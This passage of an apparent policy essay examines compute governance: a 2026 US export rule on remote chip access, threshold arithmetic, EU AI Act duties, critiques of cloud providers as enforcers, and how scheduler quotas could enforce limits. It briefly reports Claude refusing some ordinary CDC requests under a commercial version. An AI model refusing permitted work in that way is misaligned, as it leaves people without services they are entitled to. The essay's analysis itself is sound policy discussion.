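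The rule regulates the chips and their intended use, not the rental contract. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and North Korea. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the exception created by the 2009 and 2014 opinions but does not entirely overturn those opinions.

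The rule appears to be drafted this way to address the gap in authority. BIS already had power over where chips go and for what purpose, and the rule makes "renting to Chinese companies" one more purpose that needs a licence. Opponents can still quote members of Congress who said in January that existing law did not cover remote access, but those statements would help them more if the rule had declared every rental an export.

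A data centre in Japan that buys 2,000 advanced chips to serve Japanese car makers needs no licence under the new control. If it wants to rent a large share of them to a Chinese robotics company a year later, the change of use counts as a transfer even though nothing has crossed a border, and the data centre's owner or operator must get a licence first. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this holds even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. The rule also applies when exporters build the American parts into a foreign-made machine, since it has no minimum share of US content.

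In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company ignores obvious facts or deliberately avoids learning them. An operator therefore cannot protect itself by not asking who owns its customers. BIS expects "robust due diligence", including checks on whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer. Indirect access also counts, so an operator that rents to a Singaporean reseller has to consider who the reseller's customers are.

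The test still allows for honest mistakes. If a Chinese company hides behind a convincing chain of shell companies, the operator may not know about it and so may have no duty to seek a licence. The Remote Access Security Act refers to negligence, so it would also cover some operators who should have known.

Data centres that served such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of advanced chips. Officials will review applications case by case, with no presumption for or against approval.

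The new control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for an online shop or posts for a social network. BIS considers them a lesser threat to national security. The rest of the control depends on who the customer is and how much it rents, but an operator that relies on this exception must know what the customer is running or take the customer's word for it.

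Separately, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. The rule also formally repeals the unenforced 2025 framework, including its control on model parameters.

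The new control appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The official summary refers to "overseas data centers", export law defines a transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country, and those chips never left the US. An operator in Malaysia may therefore now need a licence to serve a customer that an operator in the US could serve without one. The Remote Access Security Act would cover chips in both countries, and under the unfinished identity rule, the US operator would at least know who its customer was.

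### Turning the threshold into chips

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across chips. US export controls calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Doubling the bit length usually halves the speed, so officials can use TPP to compare chips that favour different number formats.

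Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or roughly 16,000. The B200 manages about 2,250 trillion, which gives 36,000. The threshold then works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s, or

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

Nvidia sells some of its newer chips in racks of 72, and five of these racks would exceed the limit. A customer could rent 2,400 of the older A100 chips, at about 5,000 TPP each, before anyone needed a licence.

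These are small clusters by the standards of leading developers. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents come to more than 2,000 times as many. At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 TPP amounts to 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second at full speed, or 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> at 40 per cent of peak. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, would take

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds,

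or more than ten years. So nobody can train a frontier model in a reasonable time on an unlicensed allowance. The same allowance is ample for specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, would need at most four days.

The threshold measures capacity at a given moment, while the 2023 order counted the total operations in a run. This is convenient for a data centre, which can count the chips in a contract without knowing what they compute. It also means a customer can stay just under the limit for years.

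Because a customer might try to split its rental among several sites, the rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This presumably covers two halls of one cloud region but not the data centres of two unrelated companies in different countries, so a customer could rent 700 H100s from each company. Training one model across both sites would be slow and awkward, but running copies of a finished model at both would be easy.

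The official text is also unclear about how to count several customers at one site, because it refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups rent 100 H100s each, the data centre is over the limit if it counts them together but far below it if it counts them separately. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the counting method among the main issues on which industry should consider commenting.

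### Which duties apply in real time

Most of these duties are licensing requirements. Officials grant or refuse a licence on paper before chips move or service starts, so these duties meet the test of applying before use, but no machine at the data centre has to enforce them. A few other duties require the operator to act as customers join and leave.

| Duty | Who must act | When |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for chips bound for a data centre that will serve listed customers above the threshold | Exporter | Before shipment |
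| Licence to begin such service with chips already installed | Data centre's owner or operator | Before the change of use |
| Licence to continue such service | Data centre | By 17 February 2027 |
| Checks on customers and their owners | Data centre, exporter | Before and during service |
| Licence for chips bound for the five named countries | Exporter | Before shipment |
| Reports on exempt US-owned users in those countries | Exporter | Monthly |
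| KYC checks against unauthorised remote access, under the January 2026 rule | Recipient of the chips in China | During service |

The change-of-use duty comes closest to enforcement in the access layer. An operator has to keep a running total of what it rents to listed customers and stop before the total passes 12,000,000 TPP. The operator could do this with an ordinary quota, set just below the limit and raised only after a licence arrives. This should suit supporters of both the law-first view and its rivals, because the government would make the difficult decision in advance and the software would only count.

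Customer checks involve more judgement. No register lists the true owner of every shell company, and the operator bears the penalty for guessing wrong. A cautious operator may therefore refuse any customer with a Chinese connection, including those who need no licence. The rule would then shut out customers it does not cover, and those refused would have no licence decision to contest.

### Objections to the November rule

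Who wrote the rule weakens it as an example of accountable law-making. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

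BIS also skipped the usual public comment period before the rule took effect. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That Act exempts export controls from the general statute on administrative procedure, including its chapter on judicial review. Companies can still argue that BIS has exceeded its powers or violated the constitution, but they have fewer grounds for challenging this rule than most federal rules. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

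This weakens the due-process argument in the field where US law has gone furthest. A data centre gets a published rule and a licence procedure, which is more than a customer gets from a cloud company's terms of service, but it does not get all the protections that people usually have in mind when they say that the law should decide. The Remote Access Security Act would add reports to Congress but keep the rules within the same export-control system.

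Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects serving Chinese companies "contestable". BIS had maintained since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and many operators presumably built their businesses on that advice. Requiring a licence from now on is a normal change in the law, but suggesting that the old arrangements were already unlawful would be much harder to defend, and would give companies less reason to rely on official advice in future.

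### What the EU asks instead

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on a model's "provider", the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU. A company that only rents out chips has no duty under the Act to identify its customers, measure how much computing they use or report a large training run. It would take on duties if it also offered its own models or AI systems, as the biggest cloud companies do.

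The Act also sets a threshold for computing, but in total operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US order. A cluster at the November rule's limit would need a little over a year to perform that many. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan large runs well ahead, the notice should often arrive before training ends, but the Act does not make them wait for permission.

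Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A developer that rents its chips needs its cloud company's help to provide that protection, so the Act probably affects compute providers through their contracts. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

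All this applies equally to a developer that owns its data centres, as supporters of the law-first view promise. But the Commission relies on developers' own reports, because no cloud company has to send it a second set of figures to compare. Supporters of access-layer enforcement object to this reliance. A developer that trains a large model and keeps it for internal use may also fall largely outside the Act, because most of the duties depend on putting the model on the European market.

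## The case against making infrastructure companies the enforcers

A law requiring cloud companies to report on their customers would give the Commission a second set of figures. Critics mostly accept that a provider can count chips and close accounts, but they object that a company with no public mandate would be deciding who may build and use AI, usually in private, and that a refused customer would struggle to get round the decision. The cloud market's concentration makes it easy for a government to deal with, but it would also leave a customer with few alternatives if AWS, Microsoft and Google all refused them.

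The dispute over using infrastructure companies as enforcers predates AI policy. For more than twenty years, governments have pressed internet intermediaries, the companies that host websites, run domain names and process payments, to stop conduct that officials found hard to police directly. The intermediaries' record gives some idea of how cloud companies would behave.

### Judgement without a hearing

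In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing confidential US diplomatic cables. Within ten days Amazon had stopped hosting the site, EveryDNS had stopped resolving its domain name, and PayPal, Visa and Mastercard had cut off donations. No court had ordered any of this, and prosecutors had not charged WikiLeaks with a crime. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler argued in *A Free Irresponsible Press* (2011) that the companies had done what the US constitution would have made very hard for the government to do itself. DataCell, an Icelandic company that handled the donations, sued Visa's local partner and won in Iceland's Supreme Court in April 2013, more than two years after the cutoff.

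Microsoft took more care when it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit in 2025. On 6 August the Guardian reported that the unit was storing phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud, a use that Microsoft's terms forbid. In May, Microsoft (2025) had announced that an earlier review found no violation by the Israeli military. It opened a second review on 15 August and hired an outside law firm. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, sent to employees on 25 September, the company's president, Smith (2025), said it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

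Microsoft made this decision itself, fifty days after the Guardian's article appeared. It relied on its own accounts, internal documents and messages, including records of how much storage the Israeli defence ministry used in the Netherlands. Smith wrote that Microsoft never opened the customer's content, and acknowledged that the Guardian had sources Microsoft could not reach. Microsoft discussed the decision with the ministry, but Smith mentions no outside body that could have reversed it.

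The critics' argument can stand even if Microsoft was right, as many people will think it was. A defence ministry has lawyers and other suppliers, but a start-up under the same suspicion might have neither. Enforcement also wasn't quick, even without an appeal. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

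Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) bars any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China. The ban applies wherever the organisation operates. The Decoder reported that the policy took effect immediately and was the first of its kind at a major US AI company.

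Again the company decided alone, on the general argument that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It therefore needed no evidence that a particular customer had done anything wrong. The announcement mentions no way to contest a refusal or apply for an exemption. The US government's rule of November 2026 is narrower, with a threshold and a licence procedure. Anthropic will not let a Singaporean firm that is 51 per cent owned by a Chinese company use its chatbot, but under the rule a data centre in Japan could rent that firm 700 H100s without a licence if it had no other such customers.

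Anthropic also gave a commercial reason. It worried that these customers would train their own models on its models' answers, a practice called distillation, and then compete with American companies. A public official with a financial stake in a case would normally have to step aside. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is decent evidence that its security concerns were sincere, though a company may also give up revenue to slow down a competitor.

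### What a hearing would have corrected

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was writing during a dispute with the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department was using Anthropic's model, Claude, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

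In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI made possible. The company had therefore set the limits based on its own testing and values, and if the department was dissatisfied, it could negotiate or buy from another company.

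Officials complained about private power in much the same terms as the critics of cloud enforcement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical military AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic replied that it had never believed a private company should take part in operational decisions. A hospital that relies on a commercial model would have the same worry about having to call its supplier in an emergency, and much less bargaining power.

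On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Federal agencies began removing Claude the same day. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March, took effect immediately and allowed thirty days for an appeal.

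The government's whole justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after the announcement. The government mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could do neither once it had delivered a model, and the government offered no evidence that it could. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the decision only after it sued. An exchange of letters before the decision would probably have exposed the mistake.

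Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within a month. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government had denied the company due process. She held that before officials label an American company a security risk, they must normally notify it, disclose their unclassified evidence and let it answer, at least in writing. They can act first in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money.

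The federal appeals court in Washington was more deferential when Anthropic challenged a parallel designation under a different statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, contrasting the military's needs with "relatively contained" financial harm to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security tasks. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

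Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic objects to "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and says Hegseth did not give the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree. The case was still open in November.

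Anthropic could bring these claims because the government had acted against it. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds the government but generally not private companies. If a cloud company drops a customer under its terms of service, even after an official privately asks it to, the customer may have only a contract claim. Critics can fairly say that handing enforcement to providers removes a protection that customers would have if the government itself denied them service.

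Supporters can reply that a legislature could restore the protection. A statute could require a provider to give notice, reasons and a chance to respond, and let an independent body reverse the refusal. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend a customer over material that is illegal or breaks their terms, but its rights to an internal complaint and outside dispute settlement apply to online platforms, not to ordinary cloud hosting. The Act also doesn't help customers that a provider turns away because of who owns them.

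Waiting for a hearing does little harm before a 90-day training run and much more when somebody is already copying a dangerous model. Judge Lin's exception for emergencies suggests a workable compromise, in which the provider may suspend service at once on a short list of grounds but must justify the suspension to an outside reviewer within days. But the Washington court's ruling shows that reviewers may defer heavily once a government invokes national security.

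### Why a cautious provider refuses lawful customers

Even providers acting in good faith have reason to refuse too many customers. Seth Kreimer's *Censorship by Proxy* (2006), a study of how governments use intermediaries to control speech, explains that an intermediary earns little from any one customer but may face a large penalty for serving the wrong one. The intermediary therefore has little reason to defend a customer the authorities dislike.

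Suppose a provider would make a profit *m* from a customer, would pay a penalty *F* if the customer turned out to be a prohibited one, and puts the probability of that at *p*. Ignoring any harm to its reputation, it does better to refuse whenever

*p* × *F* > *m*.

If a provider earns a profit of $50,000 from a customer and faces a $10 million penalty for serving a prohibited one, it should, on financial grounds, refuse any customer it considers more than 0.5 per cent likely to be prohibited. At that level of suspicion, 199 out of every 200 customers it turns away are lawful. The provider doesn't bear their losses, so those losses don't affect its decision.

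Tests of real intermediaries fit this prediction. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom placed an out-of-copyright text from 1871 with ten internet providers, then sent each a bogus copyright complaint. Seven removed the text. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield sampled from more than 108 million copyright removal requests, nearly all generated by software. About one sampled request in 25 targeted material that did not match the work supposedly copied, and more than a quarter had features that cast doubt on their validity. Companies told the researchers that users seldom filed the formal objection the law allows.

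Crude tools make this worse. A 2002 Pennsylvania law required internet providers to block sites with child sexual abuse images. Providers often blocked whole IP addresses, which many unrelated sites shared. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal court found that efforts to block fewer than 400 illegal sites had also blocked more than 1.1 million innocent ones, and it struck down the law. A cloud provider has a similarly blunt tool if it can only close a customer's account and can't see which job broke a rule.

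These precedents fit small AI customers better than large ones. A copyright complaint concerns a web page that earns its host almost nothing, whereas a developer training a frontier model may spend hundreds of millions of dollars. If a provider expected a $50 million profit from a customer and faced the same $10 million penalty, it would make more money by keeping the customer, even one it knew to be prohibited. With the largest customers, the more likely failure is that the provider ignores violations, which is what Heim and colleagues worry about.

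Hegseth's order to contractors caused some of the caution that Kreimer describes. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to bar them from all business with Anthropic. By then, several law firms had told clients that defence contractors might be wise to reconsider their dealings with the company, according to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A contractor that dropped Anthropic on this advice would have given up a lawful supplier because of an order with no legal force.

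A large customer can often get a mistaken refusal corrected. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, and the court saw no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result. A small laboratory with the same problem may only be able to report it through an online form.

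Lawmakers can change the provider's calculation by protecting it from penalties if it carries out prescribed checks, which lowers *F* for honest mistakes, or by letting customers claim compensation for unjustified refusals. A published list of prohibited customers would help more, because the provider would no longer have to estimate *p* for anyone on it. The provider would still have to guess about shell companies, as the November rule requires. Heim and colleagues propose checking only the biggest customers, which would spare most lawful customers because it would skip the small ones, who are the easiest to refuse.

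### Controls that spread to other purposes

Once a provider has built a system for refusing customers, someone else will probably want to use it. The British telecoms company BT built a filter called Cleanfeed in 2004 to block child sexual abuse images, a purpose few people opposed. In 2011 the High Court, at the request of Hollywood studios, ordered BT to use the same technology to block Newzbin2, a site for pirated films. The request was much easier to grant because the filter already existed.

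Officials could extend a control on computing to new targets with even less work. A cloud quota that keeps Chinese companies below 12,000,000 TPP consists of a list of customers and a number, and an operator can change either in minutes. To stop a political group or a troublesome newspaper from renting chips, officials would only need to have it added to the list. Nobody has documented such a case with AI chips, so the objection is a prediction, but the Cleanfeed precedent makes it a reasonable one.

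Legal powers also spread beyond their original purpose. Congress passed the first of the two supply-chain statutes in 2010 because it feared attacks on military computer systems. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. In 2026 the department used the power against an American company that wanted two clauses in a contract. Amodei wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

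The usual reply is that the statute can let a provider refuse service only for stated dangers and above a stated size. Judge Lin enforced a limit of that kind when she held that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk. The appeals court read the related statute more broadly, so narrow wording helps only as far as judges enforce it. Cleanfeed's extension also looks less alarming because a judge ordered it in public under a copyright statute and BT could argue against it. A legislature could require similar safeguards for AI, including an expiry date for each power and a public decision each time an authority adds a purpose. These safeguards would not cover a provider that extends its own terms of service, as Anthropic did in 2025.

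### Whose rules a provider enforces

A government can apply rules most easily at a data centre on its own territory. To find which governments have one, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, listed every cloud region (a cluster of linked data centres in one area) that AWS, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offered to the public in October 2023. Of the 187 regions, spread across 39 countries, 101 regions in 30 countries offered Nvidia's main AI chips. China had 27 of these and the United States 22, together almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Only nine regions had the H100, then the best chip available, with eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

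Lehdonvirta and colleagues sort countries by the best chips on their territory:

| Group | Countries | Best chips in public clouds | What the state could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17, including the US and China | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023) | Which models developers may train there |
| Compute South | 13 | V100 (2017) | Which finished models companies may run there |
| Compute Desert | All others | None | Nothing at a local public cloud |

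France or Japan could require an audit before a developer trains a model in a local cloud region. Chile or South Africa could stop a company from running a model locally but would have less influence on how developers build it. A country in the Compute Desert that wants AI services from the public cloud depends on models trained and run abroad. Some of these countries are rich enough to build their own facilities, but the poorest have little prospect of using chips to govern AI.

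The census counts regions rather than chips, and it leaves out private clusters and Google's own AI processors. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so a count of chips would show greater concentration. The map has also changed since 2023. Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil were all in the Compute South, and in November 2026 the US government singled them out as places from which advanced chips might be diverted.

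A state doesn't fully control the data centres on its territory. All six companies in the census have their headquarters in the United States or China and must obey their home government as well as their host. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American investigators obtain a warrant for data that an American company holds anywhere in the world, and add that China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach. If providers become enforcers, the US government could tell an American company whom to serve from its data centre in Frankfurt, even though German officials could inspect the site.

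A provider's own policy can cross borders in the same way. The Israeli unit's recordings of people in Gaza and the West Bank were stored in the Netherlands, in a building governed by Dutch law. Microsoft, an American company, applied its own terms of service to decide whether the customer could stay, and Smith describes no role for Dutch authorities in that decision.

Hegseth's order could also have taken Claude away from customers in every country. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US military, and Anthropic rents nearly all its chips from companies like these. Taken literally, a ban on "any commercial activity" would have forced them to stop renting to Anthropic. The order had no legal basis, and Judge Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing it. But a lawful order with the same wording would have the same reach, and foreign customers would have no vote on it and probably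 no standing to challenge it.

Governments that dislike this can build their own computing capacity. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point to LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Finland with 11,912 chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Even if each chip counted as an H100, LUMI would have less than 1 per cent of the capacity OpenAI was using in December 2025. The chips are American designs, so US export law may still apply to them. Under the November rule, some customers of a Malaysian-owned data centre already need an American licence.

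A treaty could reduce the problem by making providers enforce limits that many states had agreed on. It could also require the host country's consent before a provider acted on a foreign government's order. Countries in the Compute Desert would gain a say in writing the limits, but they would still rely on other governments to apply them to models in public clouds, because the census found no cloud regions with AI chips on their territory.

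## What a cloud account system and a GPU scheduler can enforce

A cloud company applies any government's limit on computing mainly through its account system and its scheduler. To enforce AI policy, the company has to connect the two so that every job is linked to a verified customer and counts towards that customer's total computing use.

### Checking who the customer is

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) designed a scheme for compute providers to check their customers' identities. They preferred controlling rented chips to controlling sold ones because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an exporter cannot take back a chip once it is abroad. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because they expected it to push China towards its own chips or other countries' providers.

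The check applies to customers whose total usage exceeds a set number of FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models at the time, and reviewing the threshold regularly. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so only a handful of customers would have exceeded the threshold, and all of them could have afforded the paperwork.

A provider would know about most of these customers in advance, because an order that large needs thousands of scarce chips and usually goes through a sales team. The sales team can start the check before anyone signs a contract. For customers who buy a little at a time, the provider would keep a running count and send warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

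The customer would have to supply proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. It would also have to give the birth date, nationality, home address and government identity number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against official registers, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet the computing to.

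Providers would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The suggested warning signs include appearing on a US sanctions list, having directors with ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding and large data transfers to such a country. Another is ordering far more computing than today's leading models need. This sign would also flag every honest developer attempting the next generation of models, so officials would need a way to clear those reports quickly.

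Shell companies are the obvious weakness. Egan and Heim hoped a US Treasury rule would help by requiring companies registered in the US to disclose their real owners from January 2024. The Treasury exempted domestic companies from that rule in March 2025, so providers now have to find out for themselves who owns an American shell company.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They expected compliance to cost much less in computing because there are so few large customers. They also report that banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. Without penalties, cloud providers would probably neglect their duties at first too.

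No government has adopted Egan and Heim's scheme as written, and the US identity rule for cloud customers is still unfinished. The export rule of November 2026 requires checks on owners, but its trigger is the capacity a data centre provides at one time, while the scheme's trigger is the total amount of computing. A scheduler needs a different setting for each measure.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked at the same checks for chip sellers. They found that most sellers do little more than collect documents. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald recommend also screening buyers against US government lists, using commercial software that searches corporate filings for hidden links. They rate this as moderately effective, since a sophisticated buyer can still hide behind owners missing from the software's database.

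### From chip-hours to FLOP

A rule written in FLOP has to become something a provider can count. The usual formula is

*C* = *P* × *U* × *T* × *N*,

where *C* is the total computing in FLOP, *P* is a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, *U* is utilisation (the share of peak speed the chip really achieves), *T* is the time in seconds and *N* is the number of chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second do about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 30 days. With 100,000 such chips, a customer would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the old US reporting threshold, in

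10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 100,000) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

On that cluster, the 50 per cent warning would come after two weeks and the 80 per cent warning on day 23. The provider would then have six days to trace the customer's owners, which is a good reason to start tracing them when the customer places the order. A threshold at GPT-4's level, around 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would leave almost no time, because the same cluster would pass it in three days.

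The provider's billing records contain the number of chips and the hours, and manufacturers publish peak speeds. Utilisation is harder to determine. If the provider hasn't measured it, Avellar and Grunewald would let the provider assume a standard figure or estimate utilisation from power use. If the standard figure is 40 per cent and a skilled developer achieves 55 per cent, the true total is more than a third higher than the reported one.

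Peak speed is also about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, and the customer chooses the format. A provider could avoid undercounting by assuming full utilisation and the fastest format, but this would overstate the total by a factor of about five for a customer who trains in 16-bit at 40 per cent utilisation.

Even a perfect count measures all of the customer's computing, which may be much more than went into any one model. Egan and Heim note that the trial runs and refinements around a training run can bring the total to two to four times that of the run alone. A customer who has used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter of that. A high count is a good reason for a provider to ask questions, but the provider would often be wrong to treat it as proof of how much computing went into a single model.

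### How a scheduler admits a job

Kubernetes is open-source software that data centres use to run programs across many machines. When a user asks to start a program, Kubernetes first checks who the user is and whether they have permission. The request then goes through admission control, which is two phases of checks that run before the system acts on the request. Checks in the first phase can change the request, for example by filling in a missing setting, while those in the second can only accept or reject it. If any check in either phase rejects the request, the whole request fails.

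One of these checks enforces quotas. The administrator gives each team a separate section of the cluster, called a namespace, and caps the number of GPUs the team can use there. The example in Kubernetes' *Policies* sets the cap at four. If a team already has four GPUs and asks for a fifth, Kubernetes rejects the request with a "403 Forbidden" error that explains why, and the new job doesn't start.

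Another kind of check can consult an outside program before it decides. Administrators use this, for example, to confirm that software carries a valid signature. A cloud company could use it to look up whether the customer had passed the identity check. That would be policy-as-code, a rule that software evaluates automatically before an action goes ahead. Kueue's *Overview* describes a similar hook that lets an outside program influence whether a job may start in Kueue, a job queue for Kubernetes. Engineers built both hooks for ordinary administration, so a provider could add an AI rule without inventing a new mechanism.

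A provider would have to decide what happens when the outside program fails. In one sample configuration for checking software images, Kubernetes allows requests when the checking service is down. It also caches each approval for 50 seconds, so a customer who loses permission could still start a job during that time. A provider could instead refuse all requests during a failure, but then a fault in the compliance system would stop every customer from starting work.

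Slurm, a scheduler common on rented training clusters, attaches limits to a combination of cluster, account and user. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, an administrator can cap the number of chips a group uses at once, or the total chip-minutes it uses over time. A cap on chips in use suits the November 2026 rule, and a cap on chip-minutes suits Egan and Heim's scheme. A job that would exceed the cap on chips in use normally waits. PPPL, a US national laboratory, tells users in *Limits enforced by the Slurm Scheduler* that such a job stays pending and that the queue displays the reason.

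### One rule as a series of tests

Suppose the law forbids any unverified customer to use more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in total. For chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the provider converts the limit to chip-minutes:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 60) ≈ 42 million.

When a job arrives, the software would run these tests:

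1. Find the customer behind the account, along with any other accounts under the same owner.
2. Look up whether the customer has passed the identity check. If so, this rule does not apply and the job may start.
3. Add up the chip-minutes the customer has already used.
4. Add the most that its running jobs could still use before their time limits.
5. Add the most that the new job could use.
6. Start the job if the sum is 42 million or less. Otherwise hold it.

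Suppose an unverified customer has used 30 million chip-minutes and its running jobs could use another 5 million. It requests 2,000 chips for 72 hours, which is 8.6 million more. The total of 43.6 million is over the limit, so the job waits. If the customer cuts the request to 48 hours, the total falls to 40.8 million and the job can start. Without the fourth test, a customer could start ten jobs at once that are each within the limit but together exceed it.

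Slurm can already do most of this arithmetic. It has a "safe" option under which a job starts only if the group's remaining allowance is enough for the job to finish. But its makers designed the limits to share machines fairly, and several details in SchedMD's documentation would defeat a legal cap:

- Slurm doesn't enforce account limits until an administrator turns enforcement on.
- Past usage fades over time. With a half-life of seven days, a customer who had used 40 million chip-minutes would appear a week later to have used 20 million.
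- An administrator can create a class of jobs that adds nothing to the total.
- A cap on one model of GPU has no effect on a user who requests "a GPU" without naming the model, even if Slurm then assigns that model.

An administrator can fix all of these. An inspector would still have to examine the configuration closely, because a quota may exist without limiting anyone.

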